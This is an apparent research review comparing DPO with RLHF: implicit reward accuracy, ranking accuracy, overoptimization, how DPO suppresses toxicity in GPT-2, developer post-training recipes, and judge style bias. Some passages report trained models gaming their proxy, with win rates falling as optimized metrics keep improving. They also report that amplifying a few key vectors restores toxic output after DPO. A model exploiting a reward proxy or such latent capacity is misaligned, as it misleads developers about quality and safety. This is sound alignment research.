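Researchers test DPO's implicit reward on preference pairs that the model did not train on, counting how often the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. Guessing would give 50%. The calculation omits the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ from DPO's derivation because it cancels within a pair. Researchers can test a separate reward model the same way, using its own scores.

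Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran both tests on three models. They trained each model on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged here over the three training sets.

| Model | Same dataset, DPO | Same dataset, reward model | Other datasets, DPO | Other datasets, reward model |
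|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

DPO's implicit reward and the separate reward model were about equally accurate on the dataset they had learned from. On other datasets, the reward model was more accurate for all nine combinations of model and training set, by 2.8 points on average. However, most of the drop in accuracy on those datasets was common to both methods, since DPO's accuracy fell by about 13 points and the reward model's by about 10.

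The other datasets differ in both their prompts and their answers, so the team also ran two tests with Gemma 2B that changed only one of these. In the first, the model trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts were similar to those in training, but a different model wrote the answers. The reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in both tests. But of the 15 pairings of a training set with an unfamiliar dataset for Gemma 2B, DPO's implicit reward was more accurate in four, by at most 1.3 points.

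The same pattern held on safety comparisons from the RewardBench benchmark, where the Gemma 2B reward model scored between 1.9 and 5.8 points higher than DPO's implicit reward. The training data made a much larger difference. After training on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward ranked 68% of the safety pairs correctly and the reward model 74%. After training on Chatbot Arena, they ranked 33% and 38% correctly, so both usually gave the worse answer the higher score. This supports the suspicion of Ivison and colleagues that Chatbot Arena voters favour toxic answers.

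The implicit reward's errors on new answers matter if a developer uses it to label the model's own answers in iterative DPO. Ordinary DPO doesn't use it to label anything. Lin and colleagues tested this kind of labeling with Gemma 2B, whose length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from a separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues had shown that a separate reward model was better at picking good summaries, and this experiment suggests that its labels are also better for training. However, the win rates have no error margins and come from one small model.

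### Why the implicit reward might generalize worse

The gap is odd because the two rewards can share the same data, loss function and underlying language model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude from theory and experiments that the implicit reward relies more than a separate reward model does on superficial cues in individual tokens. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, whereas the implicit reward is a sum of changes in the log-probabilities of the answer's individual tokens.

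Suppose the preferred answer in a training pair is "I can't help with that." DPO makes those tokens more likely. A refusal worded very differently shares few of them, so its implicit reward might barely rise. A reward model trained on the same pair would score both refusals higher if it represented them similarly. Wording is not the same as tone, but a model that had learned only the wording of a refusal would have learned little about safety.

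Yan and colleagues look for the difference in how training proceeds. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.01, DPO's gradient for the rejected answer is 20 times larger than for the preferred one. One paper argues that DPO therefore ends up only suppressing rejected answers. In reward-model training, the gradients for the two scores are always equal in size, so the paper concludes that the problem does not arise there.

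This comparison is misleading because it measures DPO's gradients with respect to probabilities and the reward model's with respect to scores. A change of 0.001 is a tenth of the rejected answer's probability but only half a percent of the preferred answer's, so it affects the loss more when it is made to the rejected answer. If we differentiate with respect to log-probabilities, which make up the implicit reward, DPO's two gradients are also equal in size. The real difference is that probabilities have to add up to 1 and reward scores don't, so likelihood displacement can make harmful answers more likely under DPO.

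Their measurements are more persuasive than the gradient argument. They trained a reward model and a DPO model from Baichuan2-33B on the same data and tracked both models' accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs. The DPO model's accuracy fluctuated much more, and the model showed more signs of overfitting. An unsuitable learning rate could also have caused the fluctuations, so this one run doesn't show that they are unavoidable.

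### Which answer the trained model finds more likely

Implicit reward accuracy measures whether training raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, but not which answer the trained model is more likely to write. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures which answer is more likely using ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

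The two measures can disagree. In the worked example for the DPO loss, the preferred answer started at a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one at −35. If training had moved them to −39 and −38, the implicit rewards would have been 0.1 and −0.3, which ranks the answers correctly, but the rejected answer would still have been more likely.

Most of the preference-trained models that Chen and colleagues tested had ranking accuracies below 60%. These are their results for four of them on a dataset of general instructions:

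| Model | Preference training | Ranking accuracy | Ranking accuracy, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 42% | 54% |
| Tülu 2 7B | DPO | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma 7B | RLHF | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | RLHF | 40% | 53% |

The unadjusted figures are probably below 50% because preferred answers tend to be longer, and longer answers have lower probabilities. The models differ in much more than their preference training, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it provides no evidence that RLHF produces a language model that ranks answers better. That limits what we can conclude from the results of Lin and colleagues, who compared DPO's language model with RLHF's reward model, which users never talk to. What the reward model has learned affects the language model only through the scores it gives to answers during reinforcement learning.

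Chen and colleagues also calculated the ranking accuracy that a perfect run of either method would reach. Without the length adjustment, the median estimates for these models over a range of $\beta$ values were between 93% and 99%. I would not attribute the whole shortfall to a training failure.

In the calculation, a unanimous vote means that nearly everyone would prefer the chosen answer, but a few raters can all agree on an answer that only 80% of people would prefer. With an 80% preference and $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training can overcome a log-probability gap of about 14, and the gaps between long answers are often larger.

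Even so, real training falls well short of the ideal. A Pythia 2.8B model trained on HH-RLHF with DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked in the wrong order when its loss on held-out data was lowest. The paper proves that a falling loss is weak evidence of a corrected order. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ in log-probability, the order becomes right only once the loss on that pair falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.47 for a gap of 5, to 0.31 for a gap of 10 and to 0.007 for a gap of 50.

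A model with low ranking accuracy can still write good answers. Other models or people often wrote the answers in these pairs, and a good model can assign a higher probability to the worse of two unfamiliar texts. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

### When further training makes answers worse

Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in DPO training. Later, the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on held-out pairs kept falling. This is overoptimization, in which the quantity being optimized keeps improving while real quality declines.

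Researchers first measured it carefully in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. Its labels trained a second, proxy reward model, and the team then optimized answers against the proxy while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

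where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, for example, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and has vanished by about 55.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in win rates as the trained models moved further from the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of $\beta$. To measure win rates, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The smallest model deteriorated soonest.

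With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. Their performance began to decline before they had seen any pair twice, so memorizing repeated examples can't explain it. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the same coverage problem that Xu and colleagues described. Length is part of the problem, since the implicit reward of weaker models correlated more closely with answer length, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

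The curve from RLHF also fitted DPO's win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the good fit is not evidence of a common cause. The fit also doesn't show which method deteriorates sooner, because the main experiments compared DPO with a published curve for RLHF rather than with PPO runs on the same data. The experiments by Tang and colleagues are closer to a direct comparison, and in them online training beat offline training at equal KL divergence.

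This 2024 study also found that, among models of a given size, neither implicit reward accuracy nor training loss had a discernible relationship with the win rate. A developer deciding when to stop DPO therefore has to judge new answers from the model. For the same reason, a three-point deficit in implicit reward accuracy doesn't imply that a DPO model's answers are worse.

### What changes inside the network

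Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced how DPO made GPT-2 medium less toxic. This small model's layers contain thousands of units, each with a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. If $h$ is the network's internal state at some point in a text, a unit adds

$$g(h \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

to that state, where $g$ is a function that stays close to zero unless $h$ points in roughly the direction of $k_i$. Some value vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. The team found them by training a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the network's state, then searching for value vectors that pointed the same way as the classifier.

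Lee and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of a harmless and a toxic continuation. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Instead, tiny adjustments across many earlier layers shifted the state $h$ away from the toxic units' key vectors, so those units were less active. When they multiplied only seven of these key vectors by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458 and the text stayed equally fluent. They conclude that DPO bypassed the capacity for toxic text without removing it.

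A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), tested this explanation by setting the toxic units in the original models to their activity levels after DPO and changing nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so quieting these units accounts for a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. The earlier experiment is compatible with this result. It showed that the units can still produce toxic text when turned up tenfold, but it did not show that quieting them had reduced toxicity.

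Lee and colleagues did not examine a PPO-trained model, so these findings do not show that DPO is more superficial than RLHF. They suggest that the KL penalty kept the changes small and widely spread. RLHF also uses this penalty, so if they are right, PPO should leave the toxic units in place too. The RLHF-trained chat models that Qi and colleagues tested also kept their capacity for harm, since a harmful opening was often enough to bring it out. To settle the question, researchers could train the same model with PPO and with DPO until both versions were equally non-toxic, and then amplify the same units in each.

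*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares how DPO and PPO change a model's weights, but not how they affect toxic units. It measures how similar the changes to Llama-3.1-8B's weights are across three training runs with different random seeds, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. For models trained to be more helpful, the similarity was 0.998 with DPO and 0.925 with PPO. For the vector that combines the changes from training towards and away from helpfulness, it was 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO.

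The paper attributes PPO's variability to noise in the reward. A simpler cause may also contribute, since each PPO run trains on answers it generates, while every DPO run trains on the same fixed answers. Either way, DPO's consistency doesn't show that it changes the model more deeply. DPO could make the same shallow change every time, and PPO could reach the same behaviour through different weights in each run.

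## What model developers report using

Developers who publish their training recipes seldom choose just one of DPO and RLHF. Several recipes from 2024 and 2025 combine DPO with reinforcement learning, but the reward usually comes from automatic checks rather than a model of human preferences. None of the seven 2026 recipes covered here lists a DPO stage, although for six of them this report relies on short summaries that may omit one. The most detailed scores come from Olmo 3, where DPO clearly improved maths and coding but barely changed safety.

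### Recipes that include DPO

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents two kinds of open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Meta describes its choices more briefly in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Order of training | Stated purpose of DPO | Reward and purpose of reinforcement learning | Comparison reported |
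|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, December 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Better reasoning than imitation can produce | Automatic checks, plus a judge model for chat; better reasoning and instruction following | Scores after each stage; reinforcement learning with and without DPO first |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, December 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Better general use, with shorter answers | The same kinds of reward; further gains in core abilities | Scores after each stage |
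| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Light SFT, reinforcement learning, light DPO | Fixing remaining problems with response quality | Source of reward not stated; better reasoning, coding and maths | A general finding, without scores |
| Llama 3, July 2024 | Repeated rounds of SFT and DPO | Alignment with human preferences | None in the final recipe | PPO needed more compute and did worse |

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards for tasks such as maths. For open-ended chat, Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, scores each answer between 0 and 1. Neither method uses a reward model trained on human preferences, so this is not RLHF in the usual sense.

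Ettinger and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, because they wanted to allow larger changes to the model and saw no harm from doing so. Their reinforcement learning stage therefore optimizes a different objective from the one used to derive DPO, so the two methods could give different results even with ideal training.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the sequence of SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards to open recipes of 2024, such as Tülu 3's. The OLMo 2 models were trained with the same sequence. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter version no longer needed a reward model once the team switched to GRPO. A recipe can therefore involve a reward model even when it optimizes a reward from an automatic check, so a report that mentions a reward model is not necessarily describing RLHF.

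### Why Meta reduced the role of DPO

Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 partly to save compute. The team also tried PPO and found that DPO did better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit constraints. PPO apparently also trailed DPO on IFEval in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. But Meta gives no scores for its comparison, so it is hard to judge how large the difference was or whether better tuning would have removed it.

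Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO but kept other parts of RLHF, including a reward model. Lambert and Timbers describe six rounds in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best ones for SFT, and DPO followed. The DPO stage mostly used the newest preference data, which came from the best models of earlier rounds, so the pairs stayed fairly close to what the current model would write. Llama 3 is therefore better evidence for repeated DPO with fresh data and a reward model than for one pass of offline DPO. Meta also modified the training to preserve the format of answers and to stop preferred answers from becoming less likely, so likelihood displacement was a practical concern for a large developer too.

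In 2025 Meta reduced the role of DPO. It trained Llama 4 Maverick with SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO for "corner cases related to model response quality". Meta says SFT and DPO can constrain a model too tightly, which limits exploration during reinforcement learning and lowers accuracy in reasoning, coding and maths. The team also used a Llama model to identify SFT data that was too easy, and removed more than half of the data as a result. Meta doesn't report the effect of changing only the DPO stage.

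Ettinger and colleagues found no such harm from running DPO first. They measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is right, on problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. Pass@K is relevant because reinforcement learning can only reinforce good answers that the model sometimes writes. Olmo 3's answers were less varied after DPO, but its pass@K was higher than after SFT for K up to 32.

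The Olmo 3 and Meta reports can both be right, because their preference pairs may have rewarded different things. Olmo 3's pairs contrasted strong reasoning with weak reasoning. Pairs that reward a particular style of answer might well narrow a model's reasoning, but Meta does not describe its pairs in enough detail to tell whether they rewarded style.

Llama 4 also shows how hard it is to attribute a change in values to one training stage. Meta reports that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. Llama 4 had different pretraining data, a different architecture and a new order of training stages, and Meta used safety data at several stages. Any of these could have contributed to the drop.

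### Using DPO when imitation stops helping

Ettinger and colleagues used DPO in Olmo 3 Think to improve the model's capabilities rather than adjust its tone. They took the preferred answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this training. Further SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average to 64.5, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

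In Olmo 3, the same preferred answers hurt when the model imitated them and helped when it learned to prefer them to worse ones, which is a counterexample to Pan and colleagues' emphasis on the preferred answers. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these answers were weaker than the SFT data the model had already seen. The team had checked many of the earlier coding and instruction-following answers for correctness, but it filtered the preferred answers only by topic and for mentions of other models' identities. That may explain why they were weaker even though Qwen3 32B, which generated them, scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks.

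The size of the contrast between preferred and rejected answers also mattered for Olmo 3 Instruct. The team first had GPT-4.1 judge answers from newer, stronger models, but this worked no better than the preference data from OLMo 2. Nearly all the answers were good, so the pairs had too little contrast. Adding answers from weak models and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average benchmark score from 55.4 to 57.4. Combining those pairs with the Qwen3 pairs raised it to 60.4. Upgrading every model in a DPO data pipeline could therefore make the pairs less useful.

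Ettinger and colleagues also used DPO to control format. Preferred answers were often much longer than rejected ones, so the team kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on some maths tests at first but did better after reinforcement learning, possibly because it made better use of that stage's fixed limit on answer length.

### What each stage changed in Olmo 3

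The team tested whether DPO was still useful before reinforcement learning, the last stage, by running that stage on the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without DPO first. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, from one run each.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

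DPO added 2.6 points on its own and still added 2.2 when reinforcement learning followed. In these averages, reinforcement learning added less after DPO (1.4 points) than directly after SFT (1.8), although the paper describes the opposite. The combination scored highest because reinforcement learning started from a better model.

The advantage was also uneven. The final model scored 50.2 on the science test GPQA with DPO first and 42.7 without it. The model trained without DPO was 0.2 points ahead on logic puzzles and 0.5 points ahead on IFEval, but such small differences mean little with one run each.

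The table lists the 32-billion-parameter models' scores after each stage. The Think model has two reinforcement learning columns because the team first stopped after 750 steps and later continued to 2,300.

| Test | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: 750 steps | Think: 2,300 steps | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
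| Coding, LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| Instructions, IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Factual recall, PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Chat, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO improved the substance of the Instruct model's answers, raising its coding score by 14 points and nearly tripling its score on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning then produced much larger gains in maths and in the Think model's ability to follow instructions, which DPO had slightly reduced. The gain in following instructions makes sense because the reward came from programs that checked whether answers obeyed explicit constraints. It also extended to constraints the model had not trained on, which IFBench tests.

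Later training can also undo DPO's effects. The Think model gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from DPO, then lost all of them by the end of the longer reinforcement learning run. On PopQA, DPO raised scores by about four or five points for both 32-billion-parameter models and both 7-billion-parameter models, and reinforcement learning then lowered all four. PopQA seems to give credit whenever the right answer appears in a response, so longer responses may explain part of the rise. Even so, the finished model's scores alone don't reliably show what DPO did.

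DPO hardly changed safety scores, although about 6% of the Think prompts and 10% of the Instruct prompts came from safety datasets. The change ranged from a gain of 1.9 points for the smaller Think model to a loss of 3.2 for the larger Instruct model. The choice of answers may be part of the reason. Some of the preferred answers for the Instruct models came from Qwen3 32B, which scored only 81.6 for safety without reasoning, compared with 92.1 for the larger Instruct model after SFT. Learning to prefer those answers could make that model less safe. DPO had a far larger effect when Xu and colleagues used safety labels.

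The rise in the Think model's safety score from 65.3 to 83.6 during reinforcement learning is harder to explain, because the prompts for that stage covered maths, coding, instructions and general chat, with no separate safety category. The judge model may have scored careful chat answers higher, or the Think model may have become better at reasoning about which requests to refuse. Ettinger and colleagues don't investigate the cause. The rise is not evidence for RLHF, since the stage used no reward model trained on human preferences, and the smaller Instruct model's safety score fell by 2.3 points in the same stage.

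Olmo 3 also reports the time and hardware used for reinforcement learning. The run for the 7-billion-parameter Think model took about 15 days with an early version of the team's software and six days with a faster one. For the larger model, the team used 20 machines to generate answers and eight to update the model. A developer without the hardware or engineering for this could reasonably stop at DPO, even if it expected reinforcement learning to produce a better model.

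### Recipes with no listed DPO stage

Most of the newer recipes rely on reinforcement learning or on copying specialist models. The entry for Mellum 2 comes from its developers' *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), and the entry for Qwen3 comes from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning. The other entries are based on Lambert and Timbers. "Not given" means these summaries leave out the reward, which a developer's full report may specify.

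| Model | Order of training | Reward in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia), June 2026 | SFT, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists | Not given |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft), June 2026 | Three specialist reinforcement learning runs, SFT on their reasoning, final reinforcement learning | Not given |
| Mellum 2 (JetBrains), May 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning | Verifiable |
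| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | More than ten specialists, then distillation | Not given |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu), February 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use | Not given |
| MiMo Flash v2 (Xiaomi), January 2026 | SFT, about six specialists, then distillation | Not given |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot), January 2026 | SFT on text, then reinforcement learning on text and images | Not given |
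| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | Six specialists from reinforcement learning, SFT on their answers, one mixed reinforcement learning run | Not given |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba), 2025 | SFT on long reasoning, reasoning reinforcement learning, a fusion stage, general reinforcement learning | Verifiable for reasoning; not given for the general stage |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | SFT, reasoning reinforcement learning, SFT on the best outputs, final reinforcement learning | Mainly verifiable |

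The missing DPO stages don't show that these developers tested DPO and rejected it. Lambert and Timbers summarize each recipe in only a line or two, and they say MiMo's specialists were made with older-style recipes, which could include DPO.

Mellum 2's developers say they avoided RLHF because a program can check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data. They therefore didn't need a reward model, whose errors might overwhelm the useful signal. Their explanation doesn't include a comparison with DPO.

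The newest of these methods is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A developer trains a separate specialist, or teacher, for each subject. One general model, the student, then writes its own answers, and at each token training reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the relevant teacher. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. If the student gives each a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the divergence is about 0.83. It reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student learns to refuse in this case whether the teacher got the habit from RLHF, DPO or SFT.

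Lambert and Timbers attribute the spread of this method partly to conflicts between skills, because combining maths, coding and agentic tasks in one reinforcement learning run eventually improves some at the expense of others. They also point out that different teams can train specialists in parallel. This organizational advantage would favour the method even if the resulting model were no better aligned.

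Training on other models' outputs makes it even harder to trace where a behaviour came from. DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage used the best outputs of a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Think's DPO pairs came from Qwen3 models, whose training included reinforcement learning. Some of what Olmo 3 Think learned through DPO may therefore have come from Qwen3's reinforcement learning.

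### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Lambert and Timbers write that closed recipes in 2024 used many stages of RLHF, but they don't name the companies. Their 2026 survey has no entry for a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's detailed account of InstructGPT dates from 2022, and its DPO advice to customers is about adjusting finished models, so neither shows how OpenAI trains its current ones. If a developer hasn't described how it did a model's preference training, the model's good or bad behaviour isn't evidence for either DPO or RLHF.

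## What the published comparisons measure and what they omit

Developers' recipes rarely isolate the effect of one training stage, so the best evidence on whether DPO matches RLHF comes from experiments that apply both methods to the same starting model. These experiments cover chat quality, maths and coding fairly well, safety less well, and truthfulness, values and unfamiliar inputs hardly at all. Many also rely on judges that an answer's style can influence.

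### Coverage of the comparisons

Two experiments extend the evidence to other languages and unfamiliar subjects. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) trained a multilingual model on preferences in up to 23 languages. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested models on subjects that differed from those in their preference data.

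The table includes PPO, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the other samples. The table leaves out artificial tasks and the results on poems and slogans from Yan and colleagues, who don't specify whether both methods learned from the same pairs.

| Study | Model size | Source of preferences | Reward in reinforcement learning | Judge or measure | Outcomes |
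|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | 0.8B, 6B | Sentiment classifier; human comparisons | The classifier; learned | The classifier; GPT-4; people | Sentiment, summary quality |
| Ivison and colleagues, 2024 | 13B | People, forum votes, language models | Learned | Benchmarks; judge model for chat | Knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety, instructions |
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | 7B to 34B | Human labels; test cases for code | Learned; verifiable for code | GPT-4; learned scorers; hidden tests | Dialogue, safety, helpfulness, coding |
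| *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, 2024 | 8B | Data in 1, 5 or 23 languages | Learned | Win rates; benchmarks | Chat quality and knowledge across languages |
| Meta's online DPO study, 2025 | 8B | Model's own answers, scored automatically | Learned; verifiable for maths | Judge models; answer checks | Chat quality, maths |
| Bhatia and colleagues, 2025 | 3B to 8B | Public datasets; generated opposing opinions | Learned | GPT-4o | Stances on 11 topics |
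| Ali and colleagues, 2025 | 1B to 14B | Ratings by 1,095 people | Derived from the ratings | GPT-4o-mini | Toxicity, emotional awareness |
| Shi and colleagues, 2026 | 0.8B | Harmlessness scorer | Learned, or the scorer itself | The same scorer | Harmlessness |
| Li, 2026 | 0.5B, 1.5B | Model's own maths answers | Verifiable | Answer checks | Maths, general reasoning |
| Karouzos and colleagues, 2026 | 7B, 8B | People; a stronger model | Learned | GPT-5-nano; moderation classifier | Summaries, helpfulness and safety on familiar and unfamiliar subjects |

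Six of the ten studies measure the quality of chat answers or summaries, and four measure maths or coding. Five measure harmful or toxic answers, though Shi and colleagues used a very small model. Only Ivison and colleagues scored truthfulness, and only Bhatia and colleagues tracked moral and political stances, so claims about each of these outcomes depend heavily on one team's choices.

The largest model in these comparisons has 34 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues used it only for programming. The others have at most 14 billion. Srivastava and Aggarwal write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) that DPO can match or exceed PPO, and give sentiment control and summarization as examples. Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on both tasks in 2023, but neither task tests safety.

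### How style affects general scores

A win rate can rise with no gain in substance. Suppose two models answer equally well, but the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time. If one model writes the longer answer in 80% of the comparisons, it wins

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$$

of them. That is a six-point advantage from length alone, which is more than PPO's average lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in the experiments of Ivison and colleagues.

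Length is a familiar problem, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate topic within DPO research. A length-adjusted win rate estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long, which in this example would be 50%. The adjustment can remove deserved credit, since a longer answer may contain something the user needs. It also does not correct for layout, a confident manner or a voice the judge likes.

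Karouzos and colleagues show how much it can matter how the judge treats style. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested it on cooking questions. The models often replied like engineers, explaining heat and fat where a cook would talk about flavour, and the standard judge still rated the answers as helpful. The team then changed the judge's instructions to penalize answers written in the wrong forum's style.

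| DPO model | Standard judge | Judge that penalizes the wrong style |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering answers, then DPO | 61.5 | 57.6 |
| SFT on engineering and cooking answers, then DPO | 58.8 | 60.9 |

The new instructions reversed the ranking, although DPO used the same preference data in both rows. Neither score separates what the answers assert from how they sound, and the second judge's instructions ask it to consider style. The team reports the second judge's scores only for SFT and DPO, so those scores don't show whether the new instructions would also affect a comparison with PPO.

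A win rate can also miss repetition. In another experiment, the team used a larger model's summaries of news articles as the preferred answers and the original reference summaries as the rejected ones. This raised DPO's win rate on news from 58.1% to 78.5%. But the trained model also copied the larger model's template, which opens with "The article discusses" and then lists what the author argues and recommends. Exact matching found this template in about 10% of the trained model's summaries, compared with 0.2% of human ones.

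The judge saw one article at a time, so it couldn't detect that unrelated articles were being summarized in the same way. When the team sampled 16 summaries of each article, the score for how much they differed in meaning was only 0.07 to 0.08 for offline methods such as DPO, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. A template used in 10% of summaries can't explain the whole 20-point rise, and a repetitive summary may still be accurate. But the win rate would mislead a developer who cares about variety, because it favored less varied summaries.

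Karouzos and colleagues checked their judge against three human annotators on 60 questions from each forum. The judge agreed with the annotators 62% to 80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 69% to 77%. This is reasonable evidence that the judge can stand in for human raters, but it can't rule out a style bias, because the raters may share it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and other languages

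Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 test on news articles was an early sign that DPO might work well on unfamiliar inputs. Karouzos and colleagues ran the same kind of test with newer models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts, then measured how often GPT-5-nano picked Llama's summaries over human-written ones.

| Training on Reddit posts | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
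|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |

DPO's win rate fell by 32 points from Reddit posts to news, while GRPO's fell by only four. The researchers conclude that offline methods such as DPO specialize too much. But DPO, GRPO and PPO did almost equally well on news, and DPO's drop was larger because it did much better on Reddit posts. PPO did worse on Reddit posts than the SFT model it started from. The researchers attribute part of PPO's apparent robustness to unstable training, which seems right.

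The pattern also changed with the starting model. When the team applied the same training to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, DPO did one point better on news than on Reddit posts, while PPO did about seven points worse and GRPO eight. When the SFT stage also included news summaries, DPO did 21 points worse on news, the largest drop of the three, but its win rate there was still the highest, at 66.9%, compared with 55.9% for GRPO and 42.9% for PPO. The score on unfamiliar inputs is therefore a better way to rank these methods than the size of the drop.

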